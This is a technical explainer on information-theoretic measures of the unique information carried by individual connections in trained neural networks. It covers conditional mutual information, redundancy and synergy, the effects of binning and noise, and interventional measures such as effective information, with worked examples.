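# Measuring the unique information carried by individual connections in trained neural networks

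## What it means for a connection to carry unique information

A connection in an artificial neural network is a weighted link between two simple units, called neurons. It carries unique information about a target when its signal reduces uncertainty about that target and no other connection supplies the same reduction. Researchers who want to know how a trained network works, or which parts of it they can remove, need to measure this. The usual tools come from information theory, which began with Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Much of the vocabulary comes from neuroscientists who apply it to recordings of living nerve cells.

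The neurons of a typical network stand in layers. The first layer holds the input, for instance the pixel values of an image, and the last holds the output, for instance one number per class of object. A neuron in between takes the values x1 to xn from neurons in the layer before it and computes

y = f(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b)

The numbers w are the weights, one for each connection. The bias b is a constant that shifts the sum. The function f is a simple non-linear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result y is the neuron's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples. After training, the weights and biases stay constant, and only the activations change from one input to the next.

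Information theory applies to a trained network because its activations change from input to input. The network normally contains no randomness of its own, but its inputs come from a distribution, which may simply be a data set. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the signal on every connection as a random variable. A probability such as p(x) is then the share of inputs for which an activation takes the value x.

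### Entropy, mutual information and conditional mutual information

The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log2 [1/p(x)]

The sum runs over the possible values of X, and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.811 bits, and a coin with heads on both sides has 0 bits. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (Timme and Lapish, 2018) explains bits as the average number of yes/no questions needed to find a variable's value.

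Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable lowers the entropy of another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains in Y once X is known. Timme and Lapish give the example of two linked coins. Each coin alone is fair, but together they show the same face 80% of the time. The entropy of one coin is 1 bit, and it falls to 0.722 bits once the other coin is known, so the mutual information is 0.278 bits. Mutual information is the same in both directions, never negative, and zero only when the two variables are independent. It also cannot exceed the smaller of the two entropies. Bettencourt, Stephens and colleagues rely on this bound in *The functional structure of cortical neuronal networks grown in vitro* when they compare links between mouse nerve cells that fire at very different rates.

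Conditional mutual information (CMI) asks the same question of an observer who already knows a third variable Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

To compute the conditional mutual information between X and Y given Z, one groups the data by the value of Z, computes the mutual information between X and Y within each group, and averages the results, weighted by group size. For connections, X is the signal on the connection under study, Y is the target, and Z stands for the signals on the other connections. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) applies the idea to whole classifiers to measure how much of a network's performance a linear classifier accounts for.

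The chain rule ties the two measures together. For two sources X1 and X2 and a target Y,

I(Y;X1,X2) = I(Y;X2) + I(Y;X1|X2)

The chain rule follows from writing its left side, I(Y;X1,X2), as H(Y) − H(Y|X1,X2). Subtracting and adding H(Y|X2) splits this into H(Y) − H(Y|X2), which is I(Y;X2), and H(Y|X2) − H(Y|X1,X2), which is I(Y;X1|X2). The second term, the CMI, is therefore the information about Y that an observer of both sources would lose by no longer seeing X1.

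### Three receivers with two inputs

Three small cases show how far mutual information and CMI can differ. In each case, a receiver Y gets two inputs, X1 and X2, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Receiver | Both inputs together | X1 alone | X1 once X2 is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: X2 = X1, Y = X1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| XOR: independent inputs, Y = 1 if they differ | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
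| AND: independent inputs, Y = 1 if both are 1 | 0.811 bits | 0.311 bits | 0.5 bits |

In the copy case, X1 determines Y completely, so its mutual information with Y is 1 bit. But X2 also determines Y completely, so X1 adds no information about Y once X2 is known, and the CMI is zero.

XOR (exclusive or) gives the opposite result. If X1 is 1, then Y is 1 when X2 is 0, and 0 when X2 is 1. Both are equally likely, so X1 alone gives no information about Y. Once X2 is known, X1 determines Y, so the CMI is one bit.

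AND lies in between. Its output is 1 in a quarter of cases, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. When X2 is 0, which happens half the time, Y must be 0 and X1 adds no information. When X2 is 1, Y equals X1, so X1 adds 1 bit. The CMI is the average of these, 0.5 bits. By the chain rule, the remaining 0.311 bits are the mutual information between X2 and Y. The two inputs are interchangeable, so X1 alone also supplies 0.311 bits.

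Redundancy is information about the target that each of several sources supplies, as in the copy case. Synergy is information that the sources supply only in combination, as in XOR. Bettencourt and colleagues subtract CMI from mutual information to see which is greater. A positive difference indicates more redundancy, and a negative one more synergy. The difference is +1 bit for the copy, −1 bit for XOR and −0.189 bits for AND.

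A fourth receiver shows unique information with neither of these present. In *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, Griffith and Koch (2012) use two independent bits, X1 and X2, to specify one of four states, with each bit fixing half of the description. Each input has 1 bit of mutual information with the target, and still has 1 bit when the other is known. The CMI is therefore the same as in XOR, even though X1 alone provides 1 bit about the target in this example and none in XOR. CMI is the sum of unique information and synergy, so it does not distinguish between them.

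Researchers disagree about how much unique information each input to an AND gate carries. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) argues that independent inputs cannot overlap, so redundancy must be zero and each input has 0.311 bits of unique information, with 0.189 bits of synergy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) finds 0.311 bits of redundancy, which leaves no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy. Griffith and Koch also find some redundancy. A zero on either input guarantees that the output is zero, so both inputs can supply that same fact even though they are independent. In both accounts, unique information and synergy add up to the conditional mutual information (CMI) of 0.5 bits. The dispute is only over how to divide the CMI, which is a task for partial information decomposition.

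A single ReLU neuron can reproduce some of these toy receivers. With two weights of 1 and a bias of −1, it computes AND exactly, and with two weights of 0.5 and no bias, it reproduces the copy case. It cannot compute XOR, because its output can only rise, or only fall, as one input rises, whereas XOR rises with that input for one value of the other input and falls for the other value. A network therefore needs an intermediate layer to compute XOR. With two binary inputs, the synergy between a neuron's direct inputs will look more like AND, and a pure XOR can appear only when the target is deeper in the network or outside it.

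### One activation on many connections

A neuron usually sends the same activation x to many receivers, which makes it difficult to score its connections one by one. Each receiver gets w·x, where the weight w differs between connections.

Mutual information ignores such differences of scale. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) states the general property that I(X;Y) stays the same under any invertible transformation of X or Y. Multiplying by a non-zero weight is invertible, because dividing by the weight restores the original value. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that the signals on all outgoing connections of a neuron carry exactly the same information. If the arithmetic is exact, this is true even for a weight of one millionth. The only exception is a weight of zero, which turns the signal into a constant.

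A score that uses only the transmitted signal and some outside target is a score for the sending neuron. To tell that neuron's connections apart, the score must also use either the receiving neuron or the weight.

Suppose a neuron X1 feeds two receivers. Receiver A computes the AND of X1 and an independent bit. Receiver B gets X1 and an exact copy of it from another neuron. If the score is the conditional mutual information (CMI) between X1 and the receiver's activation, given the receiver's other input, the connection to A scores 0.5 bits and the connection to B scores zero. Both connections carry the same signal, so the scores differ only because of the receivers and their other inputs.

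Venkatesh and colleagues instead compute an information score for the sending neuron, which they call M-information flow, and multiply it by the absolute value of each outgoing weight. They acknowledge that the weighting is heuristic and justify it on the grounds that, for the same input, a larger weight has more influence on the receiver. The product is useful for ranking connections but is not strictly a quantity of information, since doubling a weight doubles the score without changing the signal's information content.

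### Information about the receiver and information about a named variable

Which of these routes makes sense depends on the target. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) point out in *Information Flow in Computational Systems* that neuroscientists use the phrase "information flow" in two ways. Sometimes they mean that one brain area drives another, whatever the signal contains. At other times they mean the flow of information about a particular variable that interests the experimenter. The paper calls this variable the message.

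Both readings apply to a connection in an artificial network. If the target is the activation of the receiving neuron, CMI measures how much the connection helps determine that activation beyond what the receiver's other inputs do. If the target is a named variable, such as the class label of an image, CMI measures how much the connection's signal adds to what other signals already reveal about the label. This second calculation does not involve the receiver, so Venkatesh and colleagues, who study named variables, needed the weight to distinguish between a neuron's outgoing connections.

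The measured information can differ greatly between the two targets. Suppose a network sorts photographs of cats and dogs, and one of its neurons tracks the overall brightness of the picture. Brightness may account for much of a receiving neuron's activation while having no relation to the animal. The connection then has high mutual information with the receiver and none with the label, but it may still help identify the animal. If another neuron's activation is the sum of brightness and some cue to the animal, an observer who knows the brightness can subtract it and recover the cue more cleanly. Conditional on that neuron's activation, brightness therefore carries information about the label, and this information is synergistic.

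The choice of variable also sets an upper limit, because a connection cannot carry more information about a variable than that variable's entropy. *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) treats a network that classifies handwritten digits as a communication channel from the true digit to the predicted one. Before training, the predictions are close to random and the mutual information between the true and predicted digits is low. When the network classifies every digit correctly, the mutual information reaches its maximum, which for ten equally frequent digits is log2 10, or about 3.32 bits. No connection in the network can carry more than this about the digit, however much it contributes to its receiver. For a label with two equally frequent values, the limit is 1 bit. A figure in bits is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the target variable and its entropy.

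The experimenter chooses the variable and can study several in the same network. In their 2021 experiments, Venkatesh and colleagues measured information about the true label and, separately, information about a protected attribute such as gender or race. Information about the label was desirable because it made the classifier accurate, while information about the attribute was undesirable because it made the classifier biased.

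### Why the weight is a poor guide

A connection's importance can't be read off its weight alone, although that would be much simpler and require no data. A large weight magnifies whatever comes through the connection, but its size doesn't show whether anything comes through or whether it is new.

If a ReLU neuron's weighted sum is negative for every input in the data, its activation is always zero, and the receiver gets zero whether the outgoing weight is 0.1 or 100. The sender's activation has no entropy, so it can have no mutual information with anything. A constant nonzero activation also carries no information, since it only shifts the receiver's bias.

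Duplication is harder to spot because it can be detected only from the neurons' joint activations, not from their weights. If two neurons have identical activations and large weights into the same receiver, each connection affects the receiver substantially, but each has a CMI of zero given the other, for the same reason as in the copy example.

A ranking of connections by weight also depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a ReLU network, one can multiply all of a neuron's incoming weights and its bias by ten and divide all its outgoing weights by ten without changing the function the network computes. Mutual information and CMI do not change either, because of the invariance property.

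The weight is still useful. A neuron may carry a lot of information about the label, but if its outgoing weights are zero, none of that information reaches other neurons. The sign of a weight also shows whether a connection pushes its receiver up or down, which information measures do not show. Timme and Lapish make this point about nerve cells: finding that two neurons share 0.05 bits does not show whether one excites or inhibits the other.

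### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

Neuroscientists use separate terms for a brain's wiring and the activity they observe in it, and the distinction is just as useful for artificial networks.

Structural connectivity is the set of physical fibres and synapses in a brain, or the set of non-zero weights in an artificial network. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between activities. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, equate it with mutual information and stress that it assumes nothing about how the dependence arose. Effective connectivity is the influence that one neural system exerts on another. For Friston and colleagues, it always has a direction and always rests on an explicit model of causes. An experimenter can measure it more directly in an artificial network by setting an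 activation or a weight and observing what changes.

Researchers use the terms "functional connectivity" and "effective connectivity" inconsistently. Transfer entropy, for example, is the information that one neuron's past supplies about another neuron's next state beyond what the other neuron's own past supplies, which makes it a form of CMI. Friston and colleagues class it as directed functional connectivity because it is measured from observation alone. Newman, Varley and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the Dynamics of Neural Information Processing with Multivariate Information Decomposition*, class it as effective connectivity. Friston and colleagues' stricter usage is safer here because it distinguishes observed dependence from demonstrated influence.

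Two neurons can be connected in one of these three senses but not in another. Neurons in the same layer of an ordinary feedforward network have no weight between them, yet their activations may be strongly dependent because they respond to the same input. Bettencourt and colleagues draw this arrangement as one cell driving two others. The two driven cells share information, but the CMI between them, given the driver, is zero. This case counts against the claim in *Functional connectivity in in vitro neuronal assemblies* that functional connections are a subset of structural ones, at least if "structural" means a direct link. The silent ReLU neuron with a weight of 100 is the opposite case, with a structural connection and no functional one. *Tractography-based priors for dynamic causal models* says that anatomy constrains effective connectivity in the brain but does not determine it, a description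 that also suits artificial networks.

Most functional maps of artificial networks use correlation, which takes less computation than mutual information. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) records each neuron's activations across the training set and takes the absolute value of the Pearson correlation between every pair of neurons. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the activations of each neuron in a language model over the successive tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text as a time series and correlates these series. A second, smaller model then predicts from the resulting graph how well the language model predicts that text.

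Correlation measures only linear dependence. If X takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and Y is the square of X, their correlation is zero although X determines Y and their mutual information is 0.918 bits. Mutual information between pairs detects nonlinear dependence, but it cannot detect dependence that appears only among three or more variables. In XOR, every pair of variables is independent, and Bettencourt and colleagues warn that analyzing only pairs would miss the structure entirely.

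Neuroscientists rely heavily on functional measures because they lack a wiring diagram. In one study, the recordings covered 20, 33 and 62 cells in three cultures, an estimated 5–10% of the active neurons, and connections had to be inferred from the dependencies between cells. In a trained artificial network, every weight is known and every activation can be measured, so a CMI score can estimate how much a connection known to exist contributes. But the score still comes from observation, so it is a measure of functional connectivity, and showing that the connection has influence requires an intervention.

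### What the measurement is for

One use of these measures is in finding circuits, small sets of neurons and connections that together perform a recognisable part of the network's computation. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover suggest that information measures could identify the paths that carry the information a network uses to tell two classes apart. Most connections will have little to do with any one distinction, so scoring them by the information they carry about a particular variable gives a place to start looking.

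A related aim is to find modules, which are groups of neurons that exchange much information among themselves and little with the rest of the network. *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* uses information measures to look for them. Defining modules by connection weights instead would count silent and duplicate connections in full, which may put the module boundaries in the wrong places.

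Pruning is the most practical application. Engineers remove connections from a trained network to make it smaller and reduce the computation it needs, and Venkatesh and colleagues removed them to make a classifier less biased. A CMI near zero suggests that a connection can be removed, but the scores have to be computed again after each cut. In the copy example, both connections score zero because each makes the other superfluous, yet together they supply the whole bit. Deleting both would leave the receiver with nothing. Once one is removed, the CMI of the other rises from zero to 1 bit.

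## Choosing the source of variation in a deterministic network

The inputs to the copy, XOR and AND receivers were 0 or 1 with known frequencies, so an observer was always uncertain about something. In a trained network, the activations are real numbers and only the choice of input is random. Applying the definition of CMI literally to such a network gives most connections a score of either zero or infinity, whatever the network has learned. Researchers avoid this by introducing uncertainty, and the scores depend on the source they choose.

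### Why exact scores come out as zero or infinity

Let U stand for the whole input of the network, for instance a photograph. Every activation is a function of U. An observer who knows U therefore has no uncertainty left about the receiver Y, and learning the sender's activation X cannot reduce it further:

I(X;Y|U) = H(Y|U) − H(Y|X,U) = 0 − 0 = 0

By this standard, every connection in every deterministic network scores zero. This is mathematically correct, but entropy does not account for the computation needed to draw a conclusion from data, and a neuron can do very little computation. Suppose one part of a network receives 8633, factorises it into 89 × 97, and sends the factors to a second part, which also receives 8633. The factors follow from the number, so their CMI given the number is zero. But if the second part cannot factorise, it can only get the factors from the first part.

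Conditioning on the other senders, instead of on U, leads to the opposite trouble. Take a receiver with two senders, Y = f(w1·X1 + w2·X2 + b), and let f be invertible, which means that no two sums give the same output. The sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, has this property. So do tanh, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero. An observer who knows that X2 has the value x2 can then work backwards from Y:

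X1 = [f⁻¹(Y) − w2·x2 − b] / w1

For any w1 other than zero, Y reveals X1 exactly. All the uncertainty that X2 left about X1 disappears, so

I(X1;Y|X2) = H(X1|X2)

This quantity is infinite if X1 can still vary continuously after X2 has taken its value. For example, suppose X1 is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each digit of its binary expansion is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others, so each carries 1 bit, and Y reveals all of the infinitely many digits. The millionth digit counts as much as the first, although no later neuron could make practical use of it.

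The same argument works with a hundred other senders in place of X2. The result depends only on the sender's own remaining uncertainty, not on the size of the weight or the shape of f.

The only exception, a common one, is when the other senders already determine X1. H(X1|X2) is then zero, and so is the CMI. This happens whenever a layer has more neurons than the network has inputs. For example, a network might read two numbers and have three sigmoid neurons in its first layer. Any two of the three activations are normally enough to solve for the two inputs, which determine the third activation. Every connection leaving this layer therefore scores zero, whether or not the network has been trained. If one of the three neurons is removed, every connection from the remaining two scores infinity, again regardless of training, provided the inputs vary continuously and neither remaining activation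 determines the other.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved a related theorem about whole layers. If the input has a continuous component, and the activation function f is either leaky ReLU or a smooth, strictly increasing function such as sigmoid or tanh, the mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite for almost every choice of weights. They warn that any estimate of such a quantity from data will be finite, and will therefore reflect the estimator and the data set rather than the true value.

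### What ReLU changes

An ordinary ReLU is not invertible. For a given X2, all values of X1 that make the weighted sum negative produce the same output, zero. When the sum is positive, Y and X2 still determine X1 exactly. The CMI therefore remains infinite if, with positive probability, the sender varies continuously while the receiver is active.

For example, let X1 be zero half the time and otherwise lie between 1 and 2, and let X2 lie between 0 and 1, independently of X1. X2 has a weight of 1 and the receiver has no bias. If X1 has a weight of −1, the receiver's output Y is 0 whenever X1 is active and equals X2 otherwise. Given X2, Y reveals only whether X1 was active, so the CMI is exactly 1 bit. If X1 has a weight of +1, then Y = X1 + X2 and the CMI is infinite. The CMIs of an inhibitory and an excitatory connection of the same strength thus differ by an infinite amount, which makes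 them unhelpful for ranking the connections.

Amjad and Geiger exclude step functions (which output only 0 or 1) and ReLU from their theorem because the activations in such networks may take only a limited set of values. When they do, the information is finite but stays constant over ranges of weights. It changes only when two inputs that produced different activations start to produce the same one, or the reverse.

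### A worked example with noise

A little noise in the receiver makes the score finite. Gaussian (bell-curve) variables allow an exact calculation of how much difference the noise makes. Let

Y = X1 + X2 + N

where X1 and X2 each have variance 1, their correlation is r, and N is independent noise with variance 0.1. If two Gaussian variables have variances v1 and v2, their entropies differ by ½ log2(v1/v2). To an observer who knows X2, the other sender still varies with variance 1 − r², so Y varies with variance 1 − r² + 0.1. To an observer who knows both senders, Y varies only with the noise, 0.1. The CMI is the difference between these two entropies:

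I(Y;X1|X2) = ½ log2[1 + (1 − r²)/0.1]

The ordinary mutual information follows in the same way. Y alone has variance 2 + 2r + 0.1, and it has variance 1 − r² + 0.1 for an observer who knows X1:

I(Y;X1) = ½ log2[(2 + 2r + 0.1)/(1 − r² + 0.1)]

| Correlation r | I(Y;X1), noise 0.1 | CMI, noise 0.1 | CMI, noise 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 bits | 1.73 bits | 4.98 bits |
| 0.9 | 1.87 bits | 0.77 bits | 3.79 bits |
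| 0.99 | 2.54 bits | 0.13 bits | 2.19 bits |

As the two senders become more alike, mutual information rises and CMI falls. At r = 0.99, X1 predicts the receiver very well, but X2 predicts it almost as well, so X1 adds only 0.13 bits beyond what X2 provides. At r = 0, CMI is larger than mutual information because of the same kind of synergy as in the brightness example.

The last two columns have the same weights and correlations, but lowering the noise variance from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the value for the nearly redundant connection from 0.13 to 2.19 bits. Each further tenfold cut in the noise variance adds at most 1.66 bits, but the total has no upper limit. The two senders differ only slightly, but with almost no noise the receiver's output reflects that difference in great detail. Ordinary mutual information is more stable. At r = 0.99 it rises only from 2.54 to 3.79 bits and then levels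 off at 3.82, because X2 is unknown and so acts as noise that obscures X1.

Adding noise also makes the result depend on the weight again. With a weight w1 on the first connection and noise variance v, the formula becomes ½ log2[1 + w1²(1 − r²)/v], so a connection with a weight of one millionth now carries practically no information. If the signals are Gaussian and every connection has the same noise level, connections with a larger w1²(1 − r²) score higher whatever the value of v. With other signals, changing the noise level can change the order. For example, suppose one connection delivers a signal that is either −1 or +1, and another delivers a Gaussian signal with variance 0.1, each to its own receiver. With a noise variance of 0.1, the two-valued signal supplies almost 1 bit and the Gaussian one 0.5 bits. With a noise variance of 0.001, the two-valued signal still supplies at most 1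 bit, but the Gaussian one supplies 3.33.

### Variation from the data alone

The least intrusive option is to add no noise and let the inputs supply all the variation. This fails when activations are real-valued, however large the data set. In a sigmoid network, different images almost always give a neuron different activations, if only in the tenth decimal place, so one activation at full precision is usually enough to identify the image. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* with a network that had 2^12 equally likely inputs. As they measured its activations more finely, the mutual information between input and layer settled at 12 bits, the entropy of the input, throughout training. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) calls this mutual information vacuous for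 that reason.

The other sender's activation already identifies the image, so X1 adds no information about the receiver and the CMI is zero. A connection with infinite CMI over a continuous population of images therefore has zero CMI in any finite sample of them.

A named variable such as the class label helps somewhat, because information about it is always finite. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) considers it reasonable to estimate information about the label with a suitable estimator, but calls estimating information about the input "problematic, if not futile" in deterministic networks. But the finite sample causes the same difficulty here. A neuron whose activation identifies the image also identifies its label, so at full precision every such neuron seems to carry all the information about the label. An estimator therefore has to treat nearby activations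 as alike, which requires choosing a precision.

The design of some networks already settles this choice. Engineers often use low-precision activations to save memory and computation. A neuron with 3-bit activations can take only eight values, and many images share each one. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) recommends such networks because researchers can compute information from the states the network actually uses. Ordinary 32-bit numbers are also discrete, but they can take so many values that almost no two inputs produce the same one. Counting actual states is the best choice for a network that already has low precision. Reducing another network's precision just to measure it would change the network being studied.

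### Binning as a change of definition

Binning divides the range of each activation into intervals and records only which interval the activation falls in. It is the most common remedy and the simplest to compute. With m bins per neuron, a layer of d neurons has at most m^d distinguishable states, so its entropy cannot exceed d·log2 m bits.

In a deterministic network, the true mutual information between the input and the activations is either infinite or constant. Many papers use binning to approximate it, but the approximation isn't useful because smaller bins only bring the result closer to that infinite or constant value. Goldfeld and colleagues tested this on the network from *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, in which binned information about the input had appeared to fall during training. The curve changed with the bin size, and with small bins it flattened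 at the entropy of the input. The true mutual information could not have fallen. Instead, activations for images of the same class moved closer together and began to share bins. Binned information measures this clustering, which Goldfeld and colleagues think is worth studying for its own sake.

Rescaling a signal normally leaves its mutual information unchanged, but binned scores lose this scale invariance if they depend on distances. Suppose a signal is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and eight equal bins cover that range. The binned signal has an entropy of 3 bits. Multiplying the signal by 0.1 puts all its values in the first bin, so the entropy falls to zero. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) lists scale invariance among the properties that binning destroys, along with the rule that no layer can hold more information about the input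 than the layer before it.

The dependence on scale is partly useful for measuring connections, because it gives small weights small scores, but it also requires choosing a scale. Sigmoid and tanh activations have fixed limits, which suggest a natural range for the bins. ReLU activations have no upper limit, and *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the assumed resolution must therefore be reset for every layer and at every stage of training. Stretching the bins to fit each neuron's range makes small and large weights score alike again.

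Binning affects the condition as well as the signal, and a coarse record of the other senders makes a redundant connection look unique. In the copy receiver example, now with signals spread evenly over a range, sorting X1 and Y into sixteen equal bins but X2 into only eight leaves two possible X1 bins for each X2 bin, so the copy receives a score of 1 bit.

Amjad and Geiger suggest choosing bins for the properties one wants to capture, rather than to approximate a true value. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) reaches a compatible position from theory by treating the binned network as a separate model with its own finite information. Both positions imply that the bin width is part of the score's definition, so a published score in bits means little without it. Even with the bins fixed, a finite sample introduces further error, which has to be addressed through the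 choice of estimator.

### Noise as part of the network

Gaussian noise also limits how finely a receiver can distinguish its inputs, but without sharp borders between bins. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes it as the simplest way to avoid infinite values. One can add the noise only in the analysis, which leaves the network's computation unchanged, or add it to the network itself, so that later layers receive the noisy values.

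Goldfeld and colleagues argue for the second course. If the noise is part of the operation, the information describes what the network really has available, and later layers cannot recover what the noise has destroyed. They added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to the output of every hidden neuron:

T = f(previous layer) + Z

A tanh neuron with four equally frequent inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, shows the effect of the noise. If the four outputs are far apart compared with β, the noisy output is enough to identify the input and carries 2 bits. If training pushes the first three outputs so close together that the noise hides their differences, the noisy output only separates that group from the fourth input, and the information falls to 0.811 bits. The score depends roughly on how many groups of inputs the neuron can still separate.

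Adding noise changes the network being studied, but Goldfeld and colleagues found that small amounts had little effect on four-layer classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained the networks at different noise levels β, with eight random starting points for each. The networks averaged 50 errors on the validation images without noise, 50 at β = 0.05, 51 at β = 0.1, 86 at β = 0.2 and about 2,200 at β = 0.5. Below β = 0.1, the internal activations also remained similar to those of the noiseless network.

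That experiment sets an upper limit on the noise but does not determine its value. The networks with β = 0.05 and β = 0.1 classify equally well, but by the Gaussian formula, halving β can add one bit to a connection's CMI. Goldfeld and colleagues would ideally choose the β that performs best on new data, but they sometimes use a larger one because smaller noise requires more samples.

Adding noise at every neuron creates another problem, specific to CMI. Suppose two senders compute the same signal, add independent noise with variance β² before transmitting X1 and X2, and feed the same receiver with weights of 1. Given X2, X1 still has a variance of about 2β² from the two senders' noise, and the receiver adds noise with variance β². The CMI is then ½ log2(1 + 2β²/β²) = ½ log2 3, or 0.79 bits, no matter how small β is. Nearly all of this "unique" information is about the senders' noise. If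 only the receiver adds noise, the duplicates correctly score zero. If the noise must be part of the network, a named variable such as the label is a safer target than the receiver's activation, because the noise carries no information about the label.

Two other sources of noise depend less on an arbitrary level. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) mentions data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. The alterations, such as shifts or changes of colour, supply the kind of variation the network was trained to handle. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) instead adds noise to the weights, with the most noise where changing a weight does the least harm. The result of training thus determines the pattern of the noise, but its overall level remains a free parameter. That paper calls the information that survives this noise "effective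 information", a term most of the literature uses for something quite different.

### Mutual information under intervention

In all these methods, the inputs determine how the senders vary. The experimenter can also replace a sender's activation with chosen values. The notation do(X = x) means that the experimenter sets X to x, regardless of what the rest of the network would have produced. For the two factorising modules, the natural test is to send the second module wrong factors and see whether its output changes. If it does, the second module uses the message, even though the correct factors could always be deduced from the number.

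For a sender X and a receiver Y, the procedure has three steps. First, run the network on the data as usual and record p(x), how often the sender takes each value. Then run it again, but on each input replace the sender's activation with a value drawn at random from p(x), without regard to the input. Finally, compute the mutual information between the inserted values and the receiver's activations:

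I_do(X;Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|do(x)) log2[p(y|do(x)) / p_do(y)]

Here p(y|do(x)) is the receiver's distribution when the sender is set to x, and p_do(y) is the receiver's distribution over the whole second run. Using the receiver's first-run distribution instead would be a mistake, because the sum would then also include the difference between the two runs.

The random values stay within the sender's usual range and are independent of everything upstream. This removes any dependence that arose only because sender and receiver both responded to the same input. For example, suppose one part of a network counts ducks in pictures and another counts shadows, with no exchange between them. Because ducks cast shadows, the two parts will share a good deal of ordinary mutual information, but they will share none under intervention.

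The case for drawing from p(x) is intuitive, and no theorem supports it. The procedure gives sensible answers for coin tosses, but that is a very weak test. It is also unclear how to extend it to groups of neurons that span several layers, where each group can influence the other.

Ay and Polani defined an earlier measure of this kind in 2008 and called it information flow. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) describes their version with background variables, in which one sets the background to chosen values, randomises the source, measures the mutual information between source and target, and averages over the background values. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) explains that to isolate a direct effect, the background must include all other sources, or at least enough of them to block every indirect path.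 Between neighbouring layers of a plain feedforward network, the connection itself is the only path, but the background still matters because it determines whether the observer knows the other senders' values.

In the Gaussian example with noise variance 0.1, randomising X1 gives 0.47 bits if X2 varies unobserved, and 1.73 bits if the experimenter sets and knows X2. Each figure is the same at r = 0, r = 0.9 and r = 0.99, because the intervention breaks the correlation between the senders. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) studies a variant that sets only the third variable (here X2) and lets the source (here X1) vary as it does in the data. In this example, that variant also gives 1.73 bits at every r.

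Intervention measures how much the receiver responds to the sender. Unlike CMI, it does not show whether another sender would have supplied the same signal, because it deliberately makes the two signals different. A connection that merely duplicates another therefore gets full credit. Intervention also does not remove the infinity by itself. If the experimenter sets X2 and the receiver has an invertible activation function and no noise, Y still determines every digit of X1. Without noise in the receiver, the score is finite (0.5 bits in the example) only if X2 varies unobserved and so acts as noise.

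Unlike ordinary information, information flow does not in general obey a chain rule, according to *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020), so one cannot compute the joint score of several senders by adding them one at a time. Some authors prefer to measure a connection's strength by cutting it, which is a removal test.

### Effective information

The best-developed interventional measure for neural networks randomises a whole layer at once. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, define the effective information (EI) from a layer L1 to the next layer L2 as

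EI = I(L1;L2) | do(L1 = H^max)

The expression H^max stands for maximum-entropy noise. The experimenter sets each neuron in L1 independently to random values, with all values in its range equally likely, then sorts the activations of both layers into equal bins and computes the mutual information between the layers' joint states. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) credits the measure to the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns, who wanted to capture more than statistical dependence.

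EI is calculated without using the data set. Marrow and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to explain why networks generalize to unseen inputs, and that ability should not depend on how often particular inputs occur in one data set. It is a drawback for finding unique connections, because the senders in a trained network usually produce only a small fraction of all possible combinations of activations, and EI gives the rest the same weight.

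#### One connection in isolation

For a single sender and a single receiver, EI is a fixed function of the weight that rises from zero to a peak and then falls. Marrow and colleagues place the peak at a weight of e (about 2.72) for sigmoid neurons, coth 1 (about 1.31) for tanh and 1 for ReLU. They read these constants off plotted curves and do not derive them. The curve kept the same shape with 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins, but its height varied.

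In a sigmoid example with eight bins, the sender takes values between 0 and 1 and there is no bias. With a weight of 0.1, the receiver's output lies between 0.5 and 0.525, always in the same bin, so the EI is zero. With a weight of e, the output ranges from 0.5 to 0.94 and spreads fairly evenly over four bins. With a weight of 100, about 98% of the sender's values push the output into the top bin, so the EI is again close to zero. Marrow and colleagues conclude that the most important weights in a network may not be the largest.

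That is a useful correction to ranking by weight, but the peak depends on the bins. Without them, the receiver's value would determine the sender's exactly at all three weights. The peak for ReLU is even more clearly a product of the method. A ReLU neuron with a non-negative sender, a positive weight and no bias multiplies its input by the weight and never saturates, so its EI can decline above a weight of 1 only because the bins cover a limited range.

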